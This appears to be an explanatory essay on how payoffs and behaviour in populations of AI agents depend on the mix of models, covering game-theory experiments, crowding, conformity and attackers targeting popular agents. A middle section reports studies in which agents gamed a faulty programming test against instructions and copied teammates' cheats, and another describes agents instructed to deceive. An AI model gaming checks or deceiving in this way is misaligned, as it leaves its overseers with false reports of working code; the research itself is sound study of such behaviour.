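When one type is new to the population, the odds favour randomisers. By the same formula, a lone randomiser among Hawks and Doves takes over about 1.7 times as often as a newcomer with no advantage. If randomisers make up 90 per cent of the population, Hawks and Doves displace them 1.3 per cent of the time. Nunn and colleagues therefore expect randomisers to dominate in the long run if these are the only three types that can arise.

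So a population of copies of one model would not be vulnerable in the Hawk-Dove game if the model could randomise well. The game maintains both Hawk and Dove behaviour, but not separate Hawk and Dove models. If anything, it slightly favours replacing them with a single model that mixes the two behaviours.

### Copies have to choose independently

All of this assumes that two identical agents make their choices independently. Let r be the correlation between the choices of two copies that meet. It is 0 if one copy's choice gives no clue to the other's and 1 if they always act alike. Two copies that each play Hawk 40 per cent of the time will both play it with probability 0.16 + 0.24r. Only these clashes cost anything, and each costs an agent 5 points on average, so the average payoff is

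2 − 5(0.16 + 0.24r) = 1.2(1 − r).

If the copies always act alike, 40 per cent of meetings are fights worth −3 to each and 60 per cent are peaceful splits worth 2 to each, so each copy earns zero on average. Examining the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each still plays Hawk as often as it should. Negative correlation would help, since copies that took turns so that they never both played Hawk would have a correlation of −2/3 and earn 2 points each on average.

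Correlation does more damage in large groups. Suppose N agents share a server and each asks for a slot with probability p. If every pair of agents has correlation r, then, as Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive, the variance of the total number of requests is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

With N = 100 and p = 0.4, the average is 40 requests whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is about 4.9 if the agents are independent and about 16.2 if r is 0.1. A server with room for 50 requests would overflow about 2 per cent of the time with independent agents. At r = 0.1 it would overflow about a quarter of the time, assuming the totals roughly follow a bell curve. A correlation too weak to notice between any two agents is enough to make the whole group fragile. Adding more agents doesn't help much, because at r = 0.1 the standard deviation never falls below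 about 15 per cent of the number of agents.

A mixed population has an advantage here that doesn't appear when agents meet in pairs. If 40 agents always ask for a slot and 60 never do, the total is exactly 40 every time, which is steadier than the total from even perfectly independent randomisers, though 60 users go without a slot. But an operator could assign those fixed roles to copies of a single model, so the advantage doesn't require different models.

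### Whether models can randomise

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row earns more when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column earns more when they don't, so a predictable player can be exploited. Row's prize for matching on Top and Left is k times the base prize, where k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player randomizes so that the opponent does equally well with either option. Row should therefore play Top half the time whatever k is, and Column should play Left with probability 1/k.

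Three of the six models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, have weights that anyone can download. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are commercial. When k was 8 and the models could reason before answering, all six played Top in at least 95 per cent of their replies as Row. People did no better in the earlier experiment from which Foster took the game, where 96 per cent of subjects also played Top.

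The models' apparent success at k = 2, with Top at close to half of all replies, was an artefact of the design. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, and Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies. The other models did nearly the same.

In all the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 replies that Foster read closely, the model correctly worked out the equilibrium mix but then argued for one action anyway. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

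Foster also removed the opponent and told the models what probabilities to use, to separate choosing a mix from carrying it out. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always picked the more likely action if they reasoned first, and Luna picked the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. If the copies in a population followed this pattern and were told to play Hawk 40 per cent of the time, they would all play Dove. Each would earn 2 points instead of 1.2, until a Hawk arrived. If told to play Hawk 60 per cent of the time, they would all play Hawk and earn −3 each.

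Showing the models their own earlier choices produced a different problem. Given a 50-50 target, five of the six reached about the right share, but by switching between the two options on 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who saw the last move could usually guess the next.

With a tool that generated random numbers between 0 and 1, the models could carry out a given mix of choices about as accurately as exact randomising would in samples of that size. In the game, however, using the tool was optional. Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of decisions at k = 2, but in only 7 per cent at higher values of k, where Row's large prize seems to have determined its choice.

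Foster then estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning a model's habits. For each prompt, Foster used half of the model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to measure that action's payoff. The table shows the gain over the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. It also shows the chance that two copies with the same prompt choose the same action as Row when k = 8, which would be 50 per cent in equilibrium.

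| Model | Opponent's gain, no randomiser | Opponent's gain, with randomiser | Copies agree, no randomiser | Copies agree, with randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56% | 14% | 94% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | −2% | 90% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 | 24% | 11% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 4% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8 | 22% | 4% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 7% | 98% | 66% |

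With the randomiser, the gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other four models remained exploitable.

The figures probably overstate the danger in practice. They depend on the opponent knowing exactly which prompt the model received, including the order of the options, and on the copies having identical prompts. Real agents work from different instructions and histories, which would make their choices differ. That variety would be haphazard, though, if it depended on which option a prompt happens to list first. Foster didn't test whether opponents would learn these habits.

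### Crowding a shared resource

In 1994 W. Brian Arthur based a puzzle about prediction on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant on Thursdays unless too many people go. If everybody expects a quiet night, everybody goes, and the forecast is wrong. Any forecasting method therefore does worse as more people adopt it, a nearly pure case of negative frequency dependence. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang later formalised the problem as the minority game, in which the players on the less popular side win. They found that simple agents can keep attendance near the bar's capacity if their strategies are varied and uncorrelated.

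Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language models choose in every round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. An agent won a point if it requested a unit when there were enough or held back when there weren't, and lost a point otherwise. Each agent could see how many had requested a unit in each of the previous 5 to 10 rounds. With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 per cent. Agents that each tossed a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent.

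A second set of runs had three agents and one place, and every agent in a group had the same personality. The figure was 25 per cent for groups of cautious agents, 70 for contrarians, 81 for trend-followers and 89 for optimists, compared with a random benchmark of 25.9 per cent.

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the agents move together. That may be part of the explanation, but their data don't require it, because four fully independent agents that each went 74 per cent of the time would also cause an overload in about 72.5 per cent of rounds. In the single-personality groups, a measure of how many agents were acting independently was between 2.88 and 2.98 out of a possible 3, so their choices hardly moved together from round to round, and the overloads happened mostly because the agents went too often.

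The scoring also encouraged them to go. With four agents and two places, going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying wins only if all three go. When everyone goes with the same probability p, the two options are equally good if

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which happens at p ≈ 0.65. Four independent agents at this equilibrium would overload the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than that and the larger ones did worse.

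The gap between larger and smaller models is hard to interpret. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs varied group size, capacity, personality and the method of adding randomness at once, and they report no confidence intervals for the comparison. The models are also old by now. The small ones included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the large ones included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

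Copies that can talk to one another may do better. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle that became uncomfortable at 12 visitors. The agents had no set task. They could move, remember and send messages to their neighbours, and they started with identical, empty memories. Over ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the threshold. The copies came to behave differently as their memories filled up. Some stayed outside to the end, and in one run an agent repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others.

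More information about the other agents doesn't always help, however. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games and varied how many of the others' past actions each copy could see. In the El Farol game, the group tended to do worse the more its members saw. The agents did try to avoid what the others had been doing, but negative frequency dependence steadies a population only if its members don't all react at once. When ten copies avoid the same crowd at the same moment, the bar empties and then fills up again.

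### People, models and prompts

People in the same situation vary much more than copies of one model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a game about two companies racing to develop AI. In each round a company chooses Safe, which moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward one and a half steps. The leader at the end wins a prize of 100, but the more often it has chosen Unsafe, the more likely it is to lose everything.

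Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to look for recurring patterns in the first five rounds of 340 human sequences of play and 60 from each of seven models. It found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the humans. Three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its sequences fitted no pattern.

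The comparison somewhat favours the humans. The human sample was larger than any one model's, so rare patterns were more likely to appear in it. It also came from hundreds of different people, whereas each model answered the same prompt repeatedly, but that contrast is the right one for studying what happens when copies of one model replace a crowd of people.

The models differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. On average, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, humans 56 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. A population that used several of these models would be more varied than one that used only one of them. But instructions can also change a single model's behaviour a lot. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe as leader 6 per cent of the time when the prompt described an executive with little appetite for risk,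 and 63 per cent when it described one with a large appetite for risk.

It is unclear how much of this is strategy. When Pham and colleagues quizzed a different and weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules almost perfectly but kept track of the race poorly, and it got only 59 per cent of all the questions right. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the human comparison, and some of those may also have been confused.

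### Behaviour that spreads by contact

Differences between copies can also disappear once each copy sees what the others are doing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it the other agents' current options and asked it to choose again. They didn't tell the agents to agree or reward them for agreeing.

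Let m be the lead of one option over the other, as a fraction of the group, so that a 60-40 split gives m = 0.2. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the "majority force", depends on the model and the size of the group. Near an even split, the option in the lead has a share of ½ + m/2, and an agent picks it with probability of about ½ + βm/2. If β is below 1, agents choose the leading option less often than its current share, and the lead melts away. If β is above 1, the lead grows. At β = 3.75, the value of a theoretical curve that GPT-4 Turbo's groups followed closely, an agent facing a 60-40 split joins the majority 82 per cent of the time.

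The majority force generally weakened as groups grew. Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30 agents, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level needed for full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment. More capable models could usually agree in larger groups. De Marzo cautions in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that the result shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

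No payoffs were at stake, so this is positive frequency dependence in what agents adopt rather than in what they earn. It still reduces variety, because common choices become more common. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) extends the theory to agents that start out biased towards one position, and reports tests on nine models. Conformity could trap a population in a position that its members would reject individually. A few hostile agents could push the population into that position, and it would stay there after they stopped.

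The effect can be just as strong when agents have a real task and a rule against the behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

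When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The behaviour also spread from one model to another. GPT-4.1 cheated 9 per cent of the time with no accepted cheats on the record, 86 per cent with one and 94 per cent with three. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17, 58 and 68 per cent. In both models, the first accepted cheat accounted for most of the increase.

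Approval explains only part of this. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected, but 34 per cent still cheated after a reviewing agent had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. A teammate's cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after that to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest cheated 2 per cent of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 per cent were cheating after three rounds. The cheating didn't last in these networks either, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

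Claude Opus 5.5 never adopted the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents like this could act like the resistant plants in a mixed field, because a behaviour can't spread through an agent that won't copy it. This is still a prediction, since Vaid's large networks each ran on one model. It would also be risky to assume that the same model always resists. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

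## How the payoffs of real models change with the mix

Different models often play the same game differently, so what a model earns can depend on which others share its group. Several research teams have let language models play one another in varying proportions. Their payoff tables show that a model's lead over its rivals shrinks as its share grows in some games but not in others, and sometimes the result also depends on which two models share a group.

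### From group games to a forecast

Researchers start by placing copies of two models in groups and varying the mix, such as one copy of model A with five of model B, then two with four. They record what an average copy of each model earns in each mix. Then they simulate a population whose members meet in random groups and copy whoever earns more. Unlike the measured payoffs, the simulated copying is only a forecast of what users would do.

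Two comparisons are enough to give the sign. In a large population, a rare A almost always sits with five Bs, while almost every B sits only with other Bs. A's lead when it is rare is therefore

(A's payoff with five Bs) − (B's payoff among Bs only),

and its lead when it is nearly everywhere is

(A's payoff among As only) − (B's payoff with five As).

If A's lead is smaller when A is common than when it is rare, frequency dependence between those two extremes is negative. A stable mix, as in Hawk-Dove, also requires A to lead when rare and trail when common. Because the experimenters choose the proportions, this design meets the first of Brisson's tests for a true advantage of rarity.

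### Five models and a shared target

The most detailed measurements come from Huynh and colleagues, who ran 3,950 games, 1,500 of them with two different models in the same group. In each game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they haven't contributed. If it falls short, there is a known probability, called the risk, that a catastrophe wipes out everything they have left. If players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units. A group does best by contributing exactly 120 units if the risk is above 50 per cent, and nothing if it is below.

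Each model mostly followed its own pattern of contributions regardless of this distinction. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units per round almost without exception. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly more than its share, about 21 units in total. GPT-5.6 Luna usually gave 20, but often skipped the last contribution when the others could cover it. Qwen3-235B gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then nearly always nothing, so groups of six Qwens almost never reached the target, though one more round of contributions would have met it. Grok 4.20 gave about 35 units and kept contributing after the target was secure.

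Gemini-only groups always reached the target, but five Geminis with one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Geminis split the target exactly and left nothing to cover a missing payment. Five Claudes with one Qwen reached it in all 30 because the Claudes paid more than their share. Adding one Grok to five Qwens was enough to reach the target in 25 of 30 games.

Some models also contributed less when grouped with generous models. Luna contributed 10.5 units alongside five copies of Grok, compared with about 19 alongside five copies of any other model. Gemini's contribution dropped to 14.6 with the five Groks, and Claude's to 16.1. Gemini and Claude mostly stopped contributing once the pool was full, while Luna gave less from the start. Qwen's contribution did not decline.

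### The sign depends on the pair

The table shows what happens in a large population at 90 per cent risk, using the payoffs that Huynh and colleagues measured. A newcomer's lead is its payoff in a group with five residents, minus what residents earn in a group of their own.

| Pair | First model's lead when rare | Second model's lead when rare | Outcome under imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Qwen | +2.57 | +1.95 | both persist |
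| Grok and Qwen | +6.63 | +15.98 | both persist |
| Gemini and Qwen | −0.15 | −10.48 | depends on the starting shares |
| Gemini and Luna | +3.39 | −0.20 | Gemini takes over |
| Claude and Grok | +21.78 | −4.05 | Claude takes over |

Claude and Qwen behave like Dove and Hawk. A lone Qwen among Claudes saves its last payment and the group still succeeds, so Qwen spreads. As Qwens become more common, groups begin to miss the target and Claude earns more than Qwen. Averaged over randomly formed groups, the two models' payoffs are equal when Qwen's share is about 20 per cent. Both then earn about 18.7 units, compared with 18.85 in a population of only Claudes and 2.15 in a population of only Qwens.

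Grok and Qwen both earn more in their stable mix than either does alone. The mix is about 12 per cent Groks, and both models earn roughly 8.1 units in it, compared with 2.6 in a population of Groks and 2.2 in a population of Qwens. Grok wastes money on pools that are already full, and Qwen fails for lack of a last payment, so each partly makes up for the other's fault. A population of Geminis would still earn more than the mix, at 20 units.

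Gemini and Qwen are in a coordination game. A rare Qwen among Geminis makes its group miss the target, and a rare Gemini among Qwens contributes towards a target that its group will miss. At 50 per cent risk, the tipping point is close to an even split. Depending on which side of it the population starts, it ends up all Gemini, earning 20 units each, or all Qwen, earning 10.8.

Over all ten pairs and three levels of risk, a model's lead was smaller when it was common than when it was rare in 20 of the 30 cases, larger in eight and practically unchanged in two. Negative frequency dependence was therefore the usual result. But each model could invade the other in only four cases, all of them between Qwen and either Claude or Grok. In six cases neither could invade. In the other 20, one model was ahead or level both when it was rare and when it was common. Grok was one of the two models in 12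 of the 20 cases where the lead shrank. Its partners profit most from its overpayments when Grok is common, but all of them except Qwen still earn more than Grok when it is rare.

Individual signs are less certain than the overall pattern, because most of the payoffs are averages of only ten games. At 10 per cent risk, Claude and Qwen appear unable to invade each other, the opposite of the result at higher risks. This reversal is largely because lone Qwens contributed nearly 23 units in those games, compared with about 19 at the other two risk levels. A lower risk should not make a player more generous. The cause may be chance or the seating, since Huynh and colleagues kept each model's seats in one fixed block within each set of ten games. They also used a single prompt for all the mixed groups, and in groups of one model, rewording the prompt changed how often Qwen dropped out in the last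 round and how much Grok overpaid.

### Why a larger population picks a different winner

Two players in the same group face the same pool and the same catastrophe, so the one who contributes less has higher expected earnings unless a catastrophe is certain. In a population of only six agents, a lone Qwen among Geminis earns 9.5 units at 90 per cent risk, and the Geminis earn 9.2. Each agent earns about half of what it would in a group made up entirely of Geminis, but imitation still favours Qwen because it earns slightly more than the only other agents in the population.

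In a population of 30, most Geminis play in groups without a Qwen and earn 20 units. Qwen earns only 9.5, so users have no reason to copy it. In simulations by Huynh and colleagues, a population of six was all Qwens 66 per cent of the time at 50 per cent risk and 47 per cent of the time at 90 per cent risk. A population of 30 was all Geminis almost all the time at both risk levels. The winner changed once the population reached seven or eight agents. At 10 per cent risk, where groups lose little by failing, Qwen won in both populations.

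The winner also depended on which rivals were available. Luna won in the larger population at moderate and high risk when Gemini was absent, and in the population of six when Qwen was absent. Gemini's victory over Qwen depended partly on Claude. At 50 per cent risk, a Gemini newcomer would take over a population of 30 Qwens about once in 120,000 attempts, but a Claude newcomer would succeed about half the time, and Gemini could then displace Claude. Harmless Mice could similarly make a population of Retaliators vulnerable to another newcomer.

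These simulations can't show a stable mix, because Huynh and colleagues assume that new models arrive so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population therefore almost always consists of one model, and the results are the fractions of time that each model makes up the whole population.

In a population of 30 agents at 90 per cent risk, a Claude newcomer has a reported 87 per cent chance of taking over from Qwens, while a Qwen newcomer takes over from Claudes about once in 10²² attempts. These probabilities conceal the possibility that the two models coexist. The payoffs suggest that Qwen would grow to about a fifth of a population of Claudes and stay there until chance removed it, which takes far longer in a large population than in a small one. The analysis assumes that each newcomer takes over or dies out before the next arrives. Huynh and colleagues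 cite work showing that this gives good approximations even when newcomers are fairly common, but it is least suitable where a mix is stable, because the next newcomer is then likely to arrive while both models are still present. That newcomer could be Gemini, which can invade a population of Claudes, but whether it could also invade a mix of Claudes and Qwens is unknown because no group in the experiment contained three models.

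### Selfish and collective assistants

Willis and colleagues allowed several types to be present at once. The assistants of their 512 simulated users ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and each had one of the two attitudes, making six types. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game and translated them into code. An assistant drew one of the strategies its model had written for its attitude, so the models didn't choose moves during play. Assistants could react to how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not to which ones.

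The assistants played three kinds of game, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players keep one unit or contribute it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among the whole group. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players give up one unit each. In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows if enough of them hold back. Every generation, each user's assistant played four games in random groups, and users then copied one another by the rule described earlier.

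The table gives the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best). β is the strength of selection.

| Game | Group size | Welfare, β = 1 | Collective share, β = 1 | Collective share, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | 18% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | 24% |
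| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 56% | 12% |
| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 19% | 6% |

Larger groups did much worse in all three games. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups by putting more players into each game while keeping the population at 512. This result is compatible with the advantage that a fair-share model had in a larger population, because Huynh and colleagues added agents to the population but kept six players in each game.

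The public goods game shows why group size matters. A player who contributes one unit gets back two units divided by the size of the group, a net loss of 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. This loss is the same whatever the others do, so between players who always contribute and players who never do, there is no frequency dependence, and free-riders earn more at every mix. Only strategies that respond to earlier rounds, or lucky groups made up entirely of collective assistants, can change that. If half of the assistants are collective, 1 in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, but almost no groups of 64 are.

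Assistants with a selfish attitude do not always behave harmfully. In the common-pool game with groups of four, selfish Gemini assistants made up 87 per cent of the population under the stronger selection, and welfare rose to 94 per cent. Their strategies were restrained enough to preserve the stock in small groups.

### What averages and mutation can hide

At the end of the public goods game in groups of four, all six types had average shares of between 9 and 27 per cent. Because these are averages over 100 runs, they could mean that several types coexisted within runs, or that every run ended with a single type and the winner varied from run to run.

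The reported standard errors rule this out. If 40 runs had ended all collective and 60 all selfish, the standard error of the collective share would be about 5 percentage points. Willis and colleagues report 1 point, so the runs must have differed much less, and most must have ended with both attitudes present.

Random mutation alone could explain why both attitudes were still present. In every generation, each assistant has a 0.25 per cent chance of switching to the other attitude at random, and the same chance of switching to another model. With 512 users, about 1.3 assistants change attitude this way per generation, which is enough to keep a losing attitude in the population.

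Increasing the strength of selection, β, distinguishes the two explanations. If mutation alone sustains the losing attitude, its share should drop, because mutation adds it at a fixed rate while stronger selection removes it faster. Suppose that collective assistants in groups of 64 always have the same small disadvantage. If mutation and selection balance at shares of 11, 9 and 19 per cent when β is 1, they should balance at roughly 3, 2 and 6 per cent when β is 4. The simulations gave 4, 3 and 6 per cent, so mutation alone can explain why any collective assistants remained in the large groups.

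In the collective-risk game with groups of four, however, the share of collective assistants rose from 18 to 24 per cent, when by the same calculation it should have dropped to about 5. Under much weaker selection it was 26 per cent. A stable mix, in which collective assistants gain an advantage when they become scarce, would explain why the share hardly responds to the strength of selection.

The rules of the game alone don't produce this mix. If some players always contributed and the rest never did, a free-rider would earn at least 0.11 units more per round than a contributor at every mix. The advantage that collective assistants have when they are scarce probably comes from strategies that react to what the group did before. The agents in the mix also differ mostly in their instructions rather than their models. Under the stronger selection, 77 per cent of the users ran GPT-5.4 Mini,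 and three-quarters of the collective assistants were also GPT.

### Aggressors, cooperators and deceivers

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players play many rounds and can punish each other for defecting. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked each of four models to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and repeated this with three styles of prompt. The strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 agents, all using strategies from the same model, then evolved by the Moran process until only one attitude remained.

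The payoffs show positive frequency dependence. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, cooperators did better relative to aggressors when most agents were cooperators than when most were aggressors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, cooperators trailed aggressors by 0.31 points per round when nearly everyone was aggressive, and led by 0.78 when nearly everyone cooperated. If only these two attitudes were present, cooperators would need to make up about 28 per cent of the population before their share started to grow. Cooperators do well once enough of their partners reciprocate, while aggressors face retaliation whatever the mix.

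The starting mix therefore made a large difference. With that model and prompt, aggressors took over in 24 per cent of runs when each attitude began with four agents, and in 65 per cent when aggressors began with eight of the 12. Each run continued until one type was left, so these figures are chances of taking over, not shares of a surviving mix. This method could hide a stable mix, but it hid none between aggressors and cooperators, because aggressors did not earn more than cooperators in a population of cooperators in any of the 12 combinations. Zúñiga Bolívar didn't test populations that combine strategies from different models.

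Agents that can read each other's code gave a similar result. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, copies of Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play for them and could inspect an opponent's previous program before rewriting their own. The cooperative type was told to maximise its payoff without deception, the deceptive type to deceive where that helped, and a third type simply to maximise its payoff. The replicator equation, applied to their average payoffs, had two stable end points in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, one with only the cooperative type and one with only the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the third type spread from nearly every starting mix.

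The replicator equation can show a stable mix, unlike methods that run until one type has won, so the absence of one in either game deserves some weight. However, all three types were the same model with different instructions, and the payoffs were averages of ten runs per pairing.

A simulated population can also stay mixed because the simulation rounds the number of agents of each type. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which a Gemini model and an OpenAI model played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against ten classic strategies, starting with two copies of each type. After each phase, they multiplied a type's number of copies by the square of its relative score and rounded to whole agents. In the tournament with their more advanced models and a 25 per cent chance that each round would be the last, all 12 types still had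 two copies after five phases. They describe this as a stable equilibrium. But a type with two copies gains a third only if its score is about 12 per cent above the average, and loses one only if its score is about 13 per cent below. Rounding removes smaller differences after every phase, so they never add up, and the constant numbers are not evidence for or against frequency dependence.

When the chance of a match ending after each round rose to 75 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2 per cent of the time and grew from two copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time and disappeared. The only other survivor, with eight copies, was Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent, so it nearly always defects against an opponent like Gemini. Because the two survivors behaved almost identically, neither had much of an advantage over the other.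 Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that are now old.

### Which games gave which sign

In these results, frequency dependence tended to be negative where one type could free-ride on another's contributions, and positive where players needed partners who behaved as they did.

| Game | Types compared | Sign | Evidence of a lasting mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective risk, groups of six | five models in pairs | mostly negative, positive for several pairs with Qwen | two of ten pairs, at moderate and high risk |
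| Collective risk, groups of four | attitudes across three models | probably negative | yes, mainly between attitudes of one model |
| Public goods | attitudes across three models | none for fixed behaviour | none beyond what mutation explains |
| Common pool | attitudes across three models | unclear | none beyond what mutation explains in large groups |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | attitudes within one model | positive | none |
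| Coin Game | instructions to one model | one type ahead throughout | none |

Only the first row compares models with each other at controlled shares. Both lasting pairs in that row depend on Qwen skipping the last payment, a behavior that a developer might remove in the next version. If Qwen had paid 2 units in the last round wherever it paid nothing, and all other moves had stayed the same, 298 of the 323 mixed groups that included a Qwen and missed the target would have reached it. Qwen would also have lost the small saving that lets it invade a population of Claudes.

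One would most expect negative frequency dependence in crowding games such as the El Farol bar problem. Mori and Johnson cite a theoretical result by Whitehead that agents who learn from rewards in this game sort themselves into some who always go and some who always stay away. That mix of behaviour would last, but copies of one model could fill both roles. A different model would gain from being rare only if it had a different habit, such as staying away on the nights when the majority goes. Mori and Johnson measured overload rates for whole groups, and these rates don't show whether any model earned less as its share rose.

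## Attackers who choose the commonest target

Attackers are the most likely source of negative frequency dependence among AI agents because they choose their targets, whereas researchers decided which models met in the games so far. Working out how to trick an agent takes about as much time and money whether it has a thousand users or ten million. A criminal who can develop only one attack will therefore target the agent with the most users and ignore the rare ones.

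Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the reasoning for software in general into one line:

value of an attack = (profit per victim) × (number of victims) − (cost of developing it).

Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, they point out, but not a thousand times less. Some attackers have said as much. Schneier, in *Interview with an Adware Developer*, quotes a programmer who explained that most adware went after Internet Explorer because it had the biggest share of the market. (He added that its users tended to be less savvy, so share wasn't the only attraction.)

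### Windows, Macs and a threshold of one-sixth

For years, criminals wrote a lot of malware for Windows and hardly any for Macs. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when that would change. The journalist Andy Greenberg set out O'Donnell's equation in a 2012 Forbes article, which MacSurfer reproduces.

Let f be the share of computers that aren't Macs, d the fraction of attacks that their antivirus software stops, and v the value of a hijacked computer. O'Donnell assumed that Mac users had no antivirus software at all. An attack on the majority then earns (1 − d)fv and an attack on Macs earns (1 − f)v. The two are equally attractive when

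(1 − d)f = 1 − f, which gives f = 1/(2 − d).

With d at 0.8, f is 0.83, so Macs become the better target once their share passes about 17 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on d.

| Attacks stopped on the dominant platform | Share at which Macs become the better target |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 88% | 10.7% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

If defences are equal, attackers target the majority platform. They shift to the rare one if the popular platform is better defended or the rare one has richer victims. In 2011 O'Donnell told Computerwoche that the model might not carry over to phones, because a phone and a PC are worth different amounts to an attacker. The same caveat applies to AI agents. If hijacking a rare agent that handles payments earns five times as much as hijacking a common one, the rare agent becomes the better target once it makes up 17 per cent of agents,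 even with equal defences.

### Flashback

In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. According to ;login: (2012), Macs then had a market share of about 11 per cent, so they should have been safe for a while longer. A threshold of 11 per cent would require d to be about 0.88. O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had become more effective than he had assumed. Antivirus products tested that March detected between 93.1 and 99.7 per cent of malware samples.

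That explanation makes the model predict the outbreak too early, though, whereas the old figure for d made it predict the outbreak too late. With d at 93 per cent, the threshold is 6.5 per cent, which Apple had passed years earlier, as Greenberg noted.

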